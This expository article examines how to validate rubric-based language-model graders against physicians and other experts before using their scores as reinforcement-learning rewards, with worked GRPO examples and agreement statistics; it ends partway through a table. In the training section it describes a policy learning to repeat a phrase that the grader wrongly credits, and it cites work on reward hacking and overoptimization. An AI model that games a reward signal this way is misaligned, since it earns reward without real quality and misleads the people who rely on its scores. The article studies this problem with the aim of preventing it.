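# Validating rubric graders against expert judgment before using them as rewards

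## What a rubric grader does and what validating one means

A rubric grader is a language model that checks a response, usually written by another language model, against a written list of criteria called a rubric. The response either meets or fails each criterion, and each criterion usually has a weight so that the verdicts add up to a score. Most of the rubrics discussed here are specific to one prompt, so a question about chest pain has a different rubric from a question about a drug dose.

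Researchers have used such graders to measure how good models are. A prominent medical example is HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Researchers now also use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces responses, receives a score for each, and is updated to make high-scoring responses more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that rubric rewards are attractive because open-ended medical advice has no automatic check like a test suite for code or an answer key for a mathematics problem.

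A language model may misjudge medical advice, so developers compare its verdicts with those of physicians or other experts. Validating the grader usually means making this comparison. It almost always uses ordinary responses collected before any training against the grader. It is much less clear whether agreement on those responses predicts the grader's reliability during training.

### One question, four criteria, one response

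*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released about 20,000 medical prompts, each with a rubric. One prompt describes a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning his blood is far too acidic. His base deficit, an estimate of how much alkali his blood lacks, is 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. The task is to work out how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours.

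The reference answer in the dataset multiplies base deficit, body weight and 0.3 to get 780 mEq. It then recommends only about 150 mEq in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast carries risks of its own. The rubric has seven criteria, of which these four are enough to show the mechanics:

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight |
|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 |
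| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 |
| Explains that the first correction is only partial, to avoid complications | 4 |
| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | −1 |

Suppose the policy answers: "The deficit is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Give about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours." The response meets the formula and dosing criteria. It fails the explanation criterion because it doesn't explain the gap between 780 and 150. The last criterion describes a fault, and the response meets it because it doesn't mention overcorrection.

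A grader can easily get that double negative wrong. The grading prompt in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes worked cases showing that, for a criterion with negative weight, the grader must report whether the fault is present, not whether the response is good. The prompt also requires the grader to fail a criterion with several parts if any part is missing, unless the parts are only examples after a phrase such as "for example". A response that recommended 150 mEq without giving a time period would therefore fail the dosing criterion.

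Mahmoud and colleagues turn the verdicts into a reward with a formula that handles negative weights. Write *w* for the weight of criterion *k*, and let *g* be 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if it does not:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A response earns the weight of every desirable criterion it meets and of every fault it avoids. Dividing by the total keeps the reward between 0 and 1, whatever the length of the rubric. For the response above:

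$$R = \frac{5 + 5 + 0 + 0}{5+5+4+1} = \frac{10}{15} \approx 0.67$$

Gunjal and colleagues use a simpler version, the sum of *w* times *g* over the sum of *w*. With a raw weight of −1 in the list, a perfect response would score 14/13, which is more than 1. They avoid this by rewording faults as positive criteria ("the response avoids misinformation") with positive weights. They also try having the grader read the whole rubric and return a single rating from 1 to 10. That method gives no separate verdicts to compare with a physician's, which limits how anyone can validate it.

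### From scores to training

Both of these papers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, sixteen in both papers, and the grader scores every one. The algorithm then converts each reward *r* into an advantage, which measures how far that response stands above or below its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

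Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, spells out what the sign does. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and a zero leaves the policy as it was. Here is a group of four responses to the bicarbonate question, with every criterion graded correctly:

| Response | Points out of 15 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
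| Formula, 150 mEq dose, reason for partial correction, warning about overcorrection | 15 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| Formula and 150 mEq dose, nothing more | 10 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| Formula, then advice to give all 780 mEq within four hours, with no warning | 5 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| Remark that bicarbonate may help, with no formula, dose or warning | 0 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.37. Implementations differ slightly. *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero and notes that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four would shrink all these advantages by about 13 percent without changing their order.

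Advantages depend only on reward differences within the group. If the grader scored all four responses 0.1 too high, every advantage would stay the same. An error on a single response, however, changes the advantages of the whole group. Suppose the grader credits the bare formula-and-dose answer with the explanation it lacks. This is a false positive, a criterion that the grader marks as met although an expert would say it is not. The reward for that answer rises to 0.93 and its advantage roughly doubles, to 0.88. The advantage of the complete answer, which the grader scored correctly, drops from 1.34 to 1.04.

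Small grading errors matter more when the responses deserve similar scores. *RePO* (2025) notes that if all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Suppose four responses all deserve 10 points, but the grader misreads the double negative when scoring one of them and gives it 11. That response gets an advantage of 1.73, which is more than the complete answer earned in the table, and the other three get −0.58. The entire training signal from this prompt then comes from one grading mistake on the criterion with the smallest weight.

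This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division gives extra weight to prompts on which the rewards barely differ, and they propose a variant that omits it. With that variant, the mistaken response would get an advantage of 0.05, compared with 0.50 for the complete answer in the table, so the mistake would still push the policy in the wrong direction, but a tenth as strongly.

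### Three things "validated" can mean

The narrowest test measures agreement on single criteria. A physician and the grader each judge whether a response meets a criterion, and the researcher counts how often they agree, usually with some correction for chance. The physician doesn't judge whether the criterion itself is right. The dosing criterion, for example, requires the response to recommend about 150 mEq over four hours, and a physician who would have chosen another dose must still mark the criterion as met if the response recommends this one. High agreement therefore means that the grader interprets the rubric as physicians do.

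Physicians cannot label every response in a training run, so researchers often use a stronger model or a panel of models as a reference grader instead. Mahmoud and colleagues use three models from different families and call the panel a stronger reference rather than ground truth. Agreement with such a panel does not establish agreement with physicians unless someone has also checked the panel against physicians.

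A different test checks whether the grader's total scores rank several responses to the same prompt in the same order as a physician would. This ranking is closer to what GRPO uses, since the algorithm discards everything except differences within the group. A grader can judge every criterion correctly and still rank responses differently from a physician. Every verdict on the two worst responses in the table is correct, yet the advice to give all 780 mEq scores higher than the vague remark that bicarbonate may help. A physician could well prefer the vague remark, because the reference answer treats rapid full correction as a hazard. The update would still penalize the vague remark three times as heavily as the dangerous advice.

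Conversely, if all four responses meet a criterion and an over-strict grader marks them all as failing it, the grader makes four errors without changing any response's advantage.

The broadest question is whether the rubric captures what experts care about. Suppose the complete answer, the one with 15 points, also said "No further blood tests are needed today." That is bad advice for a man this ill, and most physicians would mark the answer down heavily for it. The rubric has no criterion about further testing, so the grader gives 1.00, as would a physician who applied the four criteria faithfully. The grader agrees with the expert on every criterion, but the reward is still wrong. Restoring the three criteria left out above would not help, since they cover the steps of the calculation, the meaning of the base deficit and the use of the patient's data.

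All fifteen points in the example depend on whether the response mentions something, including the negative criterion, which penalises an omission. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that rubrics tend to take this form because a rubric writer can list the facts and warnings that should appear, but can hardly list every way an answer might be misleading, padded or subtly false. They therefore separate grader error from what they call rubric-design limitations, and look for the latter by comparing judges who see the rubric with judges who see only the responses. Human validation needs the same separation, because experts who grade with the rubric are testing the grader and have to judge the responses without it to test the rubric itself.

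A grader could match physicians on every criterion in a rubric even if no physician had agreed that those were the right criteria. This could happen with the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, which GPT-4o wrote from reference answers that stood in for expert supervision.

### Grading for a benchmark and grading for a reward

The same grader, with the same prompt and rubric, can be used in a benchmark or a training run. It will give a response much the same score in either, but the training run then uses that score as a reward to update the model.

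A benchmark grades responses that already exist, so a grader's errors make the reported score too high or too low but don't change the model. If the errors affect every model about equally, the models can still be compared. But Wolfe lists several known biases of language-model judges, including a preference for longer responses, which would favor long-winded models.

In training, the grader's verdicts affect what the policy writes next, so a rare grading error can become common. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in a hundred responses from the starting policy contains the phrase "correct the acidosis cautiously" with no reason given, and that the grader always mistakes this for the four-point explanation. A physician checking a thousand responses would see the mistake about ten times and might reasonably call the grader accurate on that criterion. But with sixteen responses to a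 group, about one group in seven will contain the phrase. Each time, the response that contains it gets four unearned points and too high an advantage, which makes the next version of the policy somewhat more likely to use the phrase. If the phrase spreads to half of all responses, the grader will be wrong on that criterion for half of all responses, even though the grader itself hasn't changed.

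This is why a grader is harder to use as a reward than in a benchmark. A benchmark grader has to be right about the responses that models happen to produce, but a grader used as a reward has to be right about responses that become common because it scores them highly. A sample collected before training may contain few or none of these. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training is prone to overoptimization, in which training continues after increases in reward stop bringing increases in quality.

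Training is more forgiving than benchmarking in one respect. A grader that is too harsh by the same amount on every response to a prompt will make a benchmark score too low but do no harm under GRPO. The two uses therefore need different kinds of accuracy, not just different amounts, and a single agreement figure can't show that a grader is good enough for both.

Developers can limit the drift by adding a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed earlier copy of itself. Liu and colleagues give the usual rationale for doing this with reward models trained on human preferences. The reward model learned from responses like those of the earlier copy, so the penalty keeps the policy writing responses that the reward model can score accurately. The same reasoning applies to a rubric grader if the responses the experts checked take the place of the reward model's training data. But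 the penalty also works against the purpose of training, which is to make the policy write responses that the earlier copy would seldom have written.

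## How far experts agree with each other, and what that implies for a grader

A grader that agrees with a physician on 78 out of 100 verdicts may not be unreliable, because a second physician would agree with the first about as often. Developers therefore compare the grader's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. Some also treat the experts' figure as the highest score any grader could reach, but this holds only under rather special assumptions about how experts err.

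### Where HealthBench physicians disagreed

HealthBench's developers had more than one physician grade the same responses. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) re-analyzed the resulting 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each a pairing of a response with a criterion. Only 34 criteria appear, each across many conversations, so the data are more informative about general demands, such as seeking missing context or referring an emergency, than about prompt-specific ones like the 150 mEq dose.

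Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so a disagreement nearly always means one "met" and one "not met". They agreed on the other 77.5%, but much of that agreement could be chance. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking "met" at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas modeled the variation in verdicts by giving each physician and each criterion its own tendency towards "met". Physicians account for 2.4% of the variance, so the disagreement doesn't come mainly from some physicians being stricter than others. Discarding the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Criteria account for 15.8%, because responses meet some of them more often than others. But the criteria that responses rarely meet aren't necessarily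 the ones physicians disagree about, and the identity of the criterion explains only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagree.

The remaining 81.8% is the residual, which Borgohain and Mariathas interpret as noise in physicians' judgment of particular cases. I think this overstates the noise.

Their model has no term for the response, so the residual also includes ordinary differences in quality, where both physicians agree that one response meets a criterion and another fails it. Their other figures allow a rough separation. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance between physicians on the same case is half the rate at which they differ, or about 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18. This suggests that about 60 of the 81.8 points are disagreement over the same response, and about 22 are differences between responses that physicians agree on. Case-specific disagreement is still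 by far the largest component.

Borgohain and Mariathas had little success in predicting disagreement among HealthBench physicians. None of 300 pairwise comparisons between medical specialties showed a significant difference. A classifier that used features such as length and wording scored 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5, and one that used numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing. Some of the disagreement may be inconsistency, since a physician might grade the same response differently on another day. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so the amount of inconsistency is unknown. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis in only 53% of cases of atypia (abnormal but not clearly cancerous cells).

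### Borderline responses and missing information

Disagreement varies with the quality of the response, though less than it first appears. Borgohain and Mariathas used the share of "met" verdicts as a stand-in for quality. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases where that share was below half, and on 1.9% where it was above 94%. The fitted curve for disagreement is an inverted U, highest for responses of middling quality and lower for clearly good or clearly bad ones.

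Part of this curve is an arithmetical artifact, because the same verdicts determine both quality, measured as the share of "met" verdicts, and disagreement. When two physicians both say "met", the share is 1 and there is no disagreement. When they split, the share is one half. Yes-or-no verdicts would therefore produce a hump in the middle even if quality had no influence. A leave-one-out version of the quality measure reduces this overlap, and using it lowered the explained variation from 8.3% to 3.0%. Borgohain and Mariathas concede that even the smaller figure may contain some of the artifact.

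Missing information has a clearer effect. Physicians had separately tagged some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty involved, which gave 8,526 cases for comparison. Physicians split on 13.2% of cases where the prompt involved no uncertainty, 13.4% where the medicine itself was unsettled, and 28.0% where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously phrased. They seem to agree less often on what a response should have done when the user left something out than on whether it handled an open medical question properly.

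However, the tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and the comparison is between different prompts, which may also have different criteria. The cases about seeking context have the highest disagreement rate in the dataset, at 30.0%. Still, a developer who tests a grader only on well-specified prompts will probably find higher agreement among physicians than one who includes vague questions from real users.

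### Agreement also depends on who wrote the response

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a second large comparison. The benchmark has Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria each, many of them specific to a single case. Two separate groups of physicians graded 11 models' responses to 250 cases, which gives 82,500 matched decisions per group. The first group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, and the second had 45, none of them residents.

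Zheng and colleagues measure agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The mean over the 11 models is 0.772, but the models differ considerably:

| Model that wrote the responses | Agreement between groups (macro-F1) | Annotators, group 1 | Annotators, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.837 | 16 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.812 | 8 | 21 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.803 | 9 | 25 |
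| Baichuan M3 | 0.791 | 15 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | 0.783 | 10 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.766 | 10 | 4 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 0.762 | 10 | 5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.760 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 0.754 | 17 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.715 | 16 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.706 | 12 | 5 |

The low scores come from a minority of cases with very poor agreement. About 28% of cases for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fall below 0.6, compared with 5 to 7% for the top three models. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to responses that are broadly sensible but leave required details implicit. In one case, a patient with diabetes reported chest tightness and near-fainting. Several criteria required explicit emergency thresholds or a warning against changing medication without advice. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a plausible overview, and the physicians disagreed on whether its general advice met those criteria. Agreement on its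 response was 0.253, compared with 0.921 for Grok 4.1 Fast on the same case.

The low agreement scores may also partly reflect a few physicians with unusual standards, since different sets of physicians graded different models. In the second group, at least 21 physicians worked on each of the four models with the highest agreement, and at most 12 worked on each of the others. The published figures are not enough to separate the effect of the physicians from the effect of the responses. If the explanation about implicit details is right, though, physician agreement will change during training whenever the policy's responses become more or less explicit.

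### Is expert agreement a ceiling?

Borgohain and Mariathas write that physician disagreement "sets a structural ceiling on performance". GPT-4.1, the grader used in HealthBench, has a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians, while physicians score between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the grader's score as mostly reflecting disagreement among physicians, not a weakness of the model relative to them.

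The idea that agreement between human annotators sets an upper limit on machine performance is much older than rubric graders. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collected explicit statements of it from the language-processing literature and found none that cited a source. They also found 20 published systems that had exceeded the agreement between human annotators. Some of these counterexamples are weak, because researchers often compare chance-corrected human agreement scores with uncorrected machine scores. But simple arithmetic shows that the limit does not hold in general.

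Suppose that every case has a correct verdict, and that two experts each give it with probability *p*, making their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. With HealthBench's agreement rate:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.775 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.87$$

Each expert is right about 87% of the time. (The equation also has a solution at 13%, which would mean the experts are usually wrong.) A perfect grader would agree with an expert whenever the expert is right, so it would score about 87%, almost ten points above the supposed ceiling. Its score would be higher because only the expert's mistakes would cause disagreement, while two experts can disagree because of either one's mistakes.

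The upper limit on a grader's average agreement with two experts is higher than the rate at which the experts agree with each other. When the experts split on a yes-or-no verdict, any grader matches exactly one of them. With an expert agreement rate of 77.5%, the most a grader can score on average against the two is therefore 77.5% plus half of the remaining 22.5%, or 88.75%. Split cases add the same amount to every grader's score, so they can't be used to tell a good grader from a bad one.

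Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used a simulation to test the claim in their title, *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators labeled items with some randomness, and a simple model learned from their labels. The annotators scored an F1 of 0.58 against each other, while the model averaged 0.67 against them. When Richie and colleagues gave the annotators different thresholds for a positive label, the model's lead grew, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to one another.

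The model fell short in 8 of the 54 settings in that second experiment. Seven of the eight involved random noise in the model's verdicts, and in all eight the annotators used information that the model lacked. This missing information is relevant to medicine, where a grader may lack knowledge that physicians apply without stating it. Richie and colleagues also found that model performance was higher when annotators agreed more, which may be why the ceiling idea seems natural.

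In ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues trained a small grader, based on Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts. Its macro-F1 averaged 0.826 against the two physician groups, while the groups averaged 0.772 against each other. The test responses came from models the grader had not seen in training, but because the data were split by model, it may have learned how the same physicians judge the same cases. The result is good evidence that a grader can exceed the supposed ceiling of agreement between experts, but weaker evidence that this one judges medicine better than a physician does.

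### When experts find the same cases hard, or make the same mistakes

The 87% figure assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every case. Neither assumption is realistic. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three doctoral students and 13 language models classify texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed more on the texts that also divided the students. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that some texts or coding rules are ambiguous, and that a model that differs from a human label is not necessarily wrong.

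Difficulty of this kind lowers the score of a perfect grader. In an extreme version, two experts are always right on 55% of cases and effectively toss a coin on the other 45%. They still agree 77.5% of the time, and a perfect grader matches either of them at the same rate, so the ceiling claim is exactly right in this case. Shared difficulty can't push the perfect grader's match rate below the experts' agreement rate, provided each expert is right at least half the time on every case. If the ambiguous cases have no correct verdict, a "perfect" grader isn't well defined on them.

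Shared mistakes are worse than independent ones because they can lead validation to favor the less accurate grader. Suppose both experts skim long responses and, on the same 10% of cases, credit a warning that isn't there. If they err independently elsewhere and agree on 77.5% of cases overall, each is right only 76.8% of the time. A perfect grader would then agree with each expert on 76.8% of cases, slightly less often than the experts agree with each other. A grader that made the same skimming mistake but was otherwise perfect would agree with each expert on 86.8%.

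We cannot tell from agreement data how often two experts make the same mistake, because those cases look the same as cases where both are right. Finding these mistakes requires an outside check, such as a slower review of the cases where the experts agreed.

### One expert or a majority

Researchers often replace the single expert with a majority vote. The table shows how often a perfect grader would match each kind of label. Any two experts agree 77.5% of the time in every row.

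| Assumed pattern of expert errors | Match with one expert | Match with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and equally likely on every case | 87.1% | 95.4% |
| Coin toss on 45% of cases, no errors elsewhere | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| All wrong together on 10% of cases, independent errors elsewhere | 76.8% | 84.8% |

Taking the majority vote of several experts removes much of their independent error, but it doesn't help on cases where each expert is effectively guessing, and it keeps every mistake they share. In the last row, even a panel of a thousand experts would be wrong on 10% of cases.

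A majority label can also easily make a grader look better than it is. A grader exactly as accurate as one expert in the first row would match another expert 77.5% of the time, but it would match the majority of three about 84% of the time, because the majority label contains fewer errors than one expert's label. Comparing that 84% with the experts' 77.5% would wrongly suggest that the grader is better than the experts.

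*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that annotator each match the same remaining annotators. The model passes if it does at least as well as half of the annotators, after an allowance for its lower cost and a correction for statistical uncertainty. The test needs at least three annotators.

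*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to data in which different people labeled different items. It replaces one human label per item with the model's and checks that disagreement within the panel rises by no more than a set limit, 10% by default. Across 20 datasets, models passed in only 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each. The test still needs three human labels for every item, which rules out the 94.1% of HealthBench cases with only two. Most of HealthBench therefore has neither a majority label nor enough data for either test.

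### What "agrees as well as physicians do" licenses

A grader that fits this description could stand in for one more physician on responses like those in the test. That result is useful, particularly for a benchmark, but modest. With HealthBench's figures, a grader that matched physicians 77.5% of the time would contradict both physicians in a pair on about 11% of all cases. A third physician with independent errors would contradict them just as often. But the physician's contradictions would be scattered, while the grader's might all concern one kind of response without changing the agreement rate.

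In ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 agreed with the physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other, with an average macro-F1 of 0.759 against their 0.772, but it was much stricter. It marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. This strictness would have little effect on GRPO training if it were uniform across responses to a prompt, but the agreement figure doesn't show whether it is.

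Outside medicine, *CulturalRiddles* (2026) found that its language-model judges agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But the judges rejected 25 to 29% of answers that were valid but different from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that humans had labeled simply correct. The judges also shared about two-thirds of their errors, so adding a second judge would have caught only some of those errors.

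Grading the same response several times and averaging the verdicts reduces the random part of a judge's error but leaves its consistent preferences in place. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured 86% consistency across a judge's repeated verdicts and 76% agreement between different judges.

If a physician graded responses during training, their unpredictable errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of responses. A grader with the same error rate that always rejected valid but unusual advice would instead train the policy to stop giving that advice.

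## Measuring agreement criterion by criterion

The measured agreement between a grader and experts on single criteria depends on which responses the developer samples, how the experts work, and which statistic summarizes the comparison.

### Collecting the labels

The developer samples prompts, preferably from the pool the policy will train on, and collects one or more responses to each. Experts see the prompt, the response and a criterion, and mark the criterion as met or not met. They should do this without seeing the grader's verdict or the reason that often comes with it, because a plausible reason may sway them and inflate the agreement.

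In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 items for testing graders on long research reports and on the logs of coding agents, which are models that edit software by running tools. Hired annotators and an internal group each labeled every item without seeing the other's labels or any grader's verdict. Written rules settled common sources of disagreement. For example, a criterion counts as met only if there is positive evidence for it, and a plan to do something doesn't count as having done it. Annotators had to flag ambiguous items instead of guessing.

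The two groups agreed on 90.4% of items. Peng and colleagues then rechecked the disagreements against the evidence to settle the final labels. The labeling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item.

Next, the developer runs the grader as it will run in training, with the same prompt and the same number of criteria per call. On the coding logs, every grader that Peng and colleagues tested with four or five criteria per call was less accurate than when it judged them one at a time, often by ten points or more. A test that presents criteria one at a time would therefore be poor evidence of the grader's accuracy in a training run that batches them to save money.

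The result also needs a margin of error. Verdicts on the same prompt aren't independent, since a grader that misreads a response may misjudge several criteria at once. If each prompt contributes *m* labels, and the grader's errors within a prompt have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the agreement rate grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose a developer has 200 labels from 20 prompts, ten per prompt, with 90% agreement and a correlation *ρ* of 0.2. The factor is 2.8, so the 200 labels give about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the 95% margin of error widens from about ±4 percentage points to ±7. A developer who doesn't want to estimate *ρ* can instead resample whole prompts with replacement many times, recompute the statistic each time, and report the range that covers the middle 95% of results.

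### Turning verdicts into statistics

A confusion matrix sorts the verdicts into four counts. True positives (TP) are criteria that both the expert and the grader mark as met, and true negatives (TN) are those that both mark as not met. False positives (FP) are met only according to the grader, and false negatives (FN) only according to the expert. The common statistics all come from these counts:

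- Raw agreement is (TP + TN) divided by the number of labels.
- Cohen's kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says "met".
- The F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) for "met" and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) for "not met". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two.
- The false-positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of unmet criteria that the grader credits.
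- The false-negative rate is FN / (FN + TP), the share of met criteria that the grader rejects.

Suppose physicians label 1,000 criteria and mark 77% as met, as they did in HealthBench. The table compares three invented graders with identical raw agreement:

| Grader | TP | FP | FN | TN | Agreement | Macro-F1 | Kappa | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
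| Always says "met" | 770 | 230 | 0 | 0 | 77% | 0.44 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Makes both errors equally often | 655 | 115 | 115 | 115 | 77% | 0.68 | 0.35 | 50% | 15% |
| Is only ever too strict | 540 | 0 | 230 | 230 | 77% | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0% | 30% |

The first grader marks every criterion "met", so it doesn't need to read the responses. Its F1 for "met" is 1540/1770, or 0.87, but its F1 for "not met" is 0, which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.44. Its kappa is 0 because its 77% agreement with the physicians is what chance alone would produce. It would be useless as a reward because it would give every response to a prompt the same score.

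Kappa and macro-F1 expose this grader, but both depend on how common each label is. A grader that makes each kind of error 10% of the time has a kappa of 0.80 if experts mark half the criteria as met, and 0.59 if they mark 90% as met. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from an audit of the AI-written health summaries in Google Search. The automated scorer agreed with human coders on 86% of judgments about one property of web pages, but kappa was only 0.26 because most pages had the property. Kappas from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare. A grader's kappa can also fall during training just because the policy has learned to meet more criteria.

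Another weakness of macro-F1 as a test of a reward is that it doesn't show whether the grader's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. With 77% of labels "met", a lenient grader with a false-positive rate of 59% and a false-negative rate of 5% would score 0.709, the same as HealthBench's grader. A strict grader with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 31% would also get that score.

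### Unearned credit and withheld credit

These two graders would train quite different policies. Peng and colleagues read through the mistakes of leading graders and found two main types. One is partial satisfaction, where the grader accepts only part of what the criterion requires. In an example they condensed from a real case, the criterion required an assistant not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to paste a secret key but explained its refusal by citing a confidential rule. The grader marked the criterion as met because the assistant had protected the key. The opposite mistake is requirement expansion, where the grader adds a requirement that isn't in the criterion, such as particular wording.

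Partial satisfaction produces false positives. Like the phrase "correct the acidosis cautiously", a fragment that earns full credit gives the policy something to repeat.

Requirement expansion produces false negatives, which withhold credit the response has earned. The policy moves away from whatever the grader rejects, so this error tends to become rarer. If the grader accepts some other valid wording, the policy can switch to it and loses only variety. If the grader rejects every valid way of meeting the criterion, the criterion no longer affects reward differences and the policy has no reason to learn it. The tendency of false negatives to become rarer is a reason to prefer the stricter of the two graders above, although a grader that rejects 31% of good work also wastes a lot of training signal.

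For criteria with negative weights, the two errors have the opposite effects. A grader that overlooks a fault makes a false negative, which gives the response unearned credit. About 30% of the HealthBench criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used describe content to avoid. A false-positive rate pooled over all criteria mixes errors that reward bad responses with errors that penalize good ones, so developers should tabulate positive and negative criteria separately.

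Known error rates can repair a benchmark average but not a reward. Agnoli and colleagues used a classifier to check whether the web pages cited in Google's summaries supported the statements attached to them. It found support for 47.1% of the statements. On 100 statements that people had also judged, the classifier recognized 76.1% of the supported ones and 90.9% of the unsupported ones. A standard correction from epidemiology then gives

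$$\frac{0.471 + 0.909 - 1}{0.761 + 0.909 - 1} \approx 0.567$$

The corrected estimate is 56.7%, with a 95% interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. The uncorrected interval was about two points wide. The extra uncertainty comes from having just 100 human labels. Even a precise correction wouldn't help in training, because it adjusts the average without identifying which verdicts were wrong.

### Checks against physicians and health experts

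Agnoli and colleagues also repeated HealthBench's check of its own grader, GPT-4.1. They used OpenAI's published code to draw a sample of 3,000 of the 29,511 cases. The sample had 6,200 physician verdicts, and they compared GPT-4.1 with every physician who had graded each case. Macro-F1 was 0.707, against the published 0.709.

Another team can therefore reproduce the figure with the same model, prompt and labels, which is useful to know about a commercial model that outsiders can't inspect. But reproducing the figure isn't independent evidence that the grader is right, because the physician verdicts are a subset of the original ones.

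The check also covers only a small part of what Agnoli and colleagues used the grader for. GPT-4.1 applied 41,180 criteria to Google's summaries, and 35,028 of these (85%) were specific to one conversation. The physician verdicts cover only HealthBench's 34 general criteria, so anyone who trains on prompt-specific rubrics and cites the HealthBench figure is also relying on a check that didn't test that kind of criterion.

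GPT-4.1 may be too lenient on at least one of the general criteria. It found no factual errors in 93.4% of the summaries it checked for them. Many rubrics also name a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that the response should avoid, and GPT-4.1 found such a claim in 28% of the summaries that had passed the general check. Some of these claims may be harmful without being false, and some of the verdicts on specific claims may be wrong. But most of the conflict probably arises because the grader misses errors when the criterion doesn't specify what to look for.

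Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested RubricsTree, a set of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for AI health assistants that can read a user's lab results and wearable-device data. Six experts judged responses, and the grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.787 against them. An earlier method that rates responses on general principles reached 0.431. The figure for RubricsTree varied with the kind of question:

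| Kind of question | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Health data | 1.000 |
| Advice and action plans | 0.806 |
| Symptoms | 0.724 |
| Medical explanations | 0.657 |

A kappa of 1 means no disagreements, which is easier to achieve on a small sample. The lower figures are probably a better guide to how well the grader would work as a medical reward, because questions about symptoms and explanations leave more room for clinical judgment than questions that can be answered by reading a user's data.

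Only one of the six experts was a physician, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The panel was also only "mostly disjoint" from the one that developed the criteria. Someone who helped write a criterion knows what it was meant to cover, so an outside physician who has only its text might agree with the grader less often.

### Checks in software, research, law and finance

Graders have done better on software. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, built a benchmark in which coding agents answer questions about a codebase, write tests and reorganize existing code. Experienced engineers wrote the rubrics, and three experts reviewed them and removed criteria that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. To choose a grader, Raghavendra and colleagues compared three models with people on 200 verdicts:

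| Grader | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
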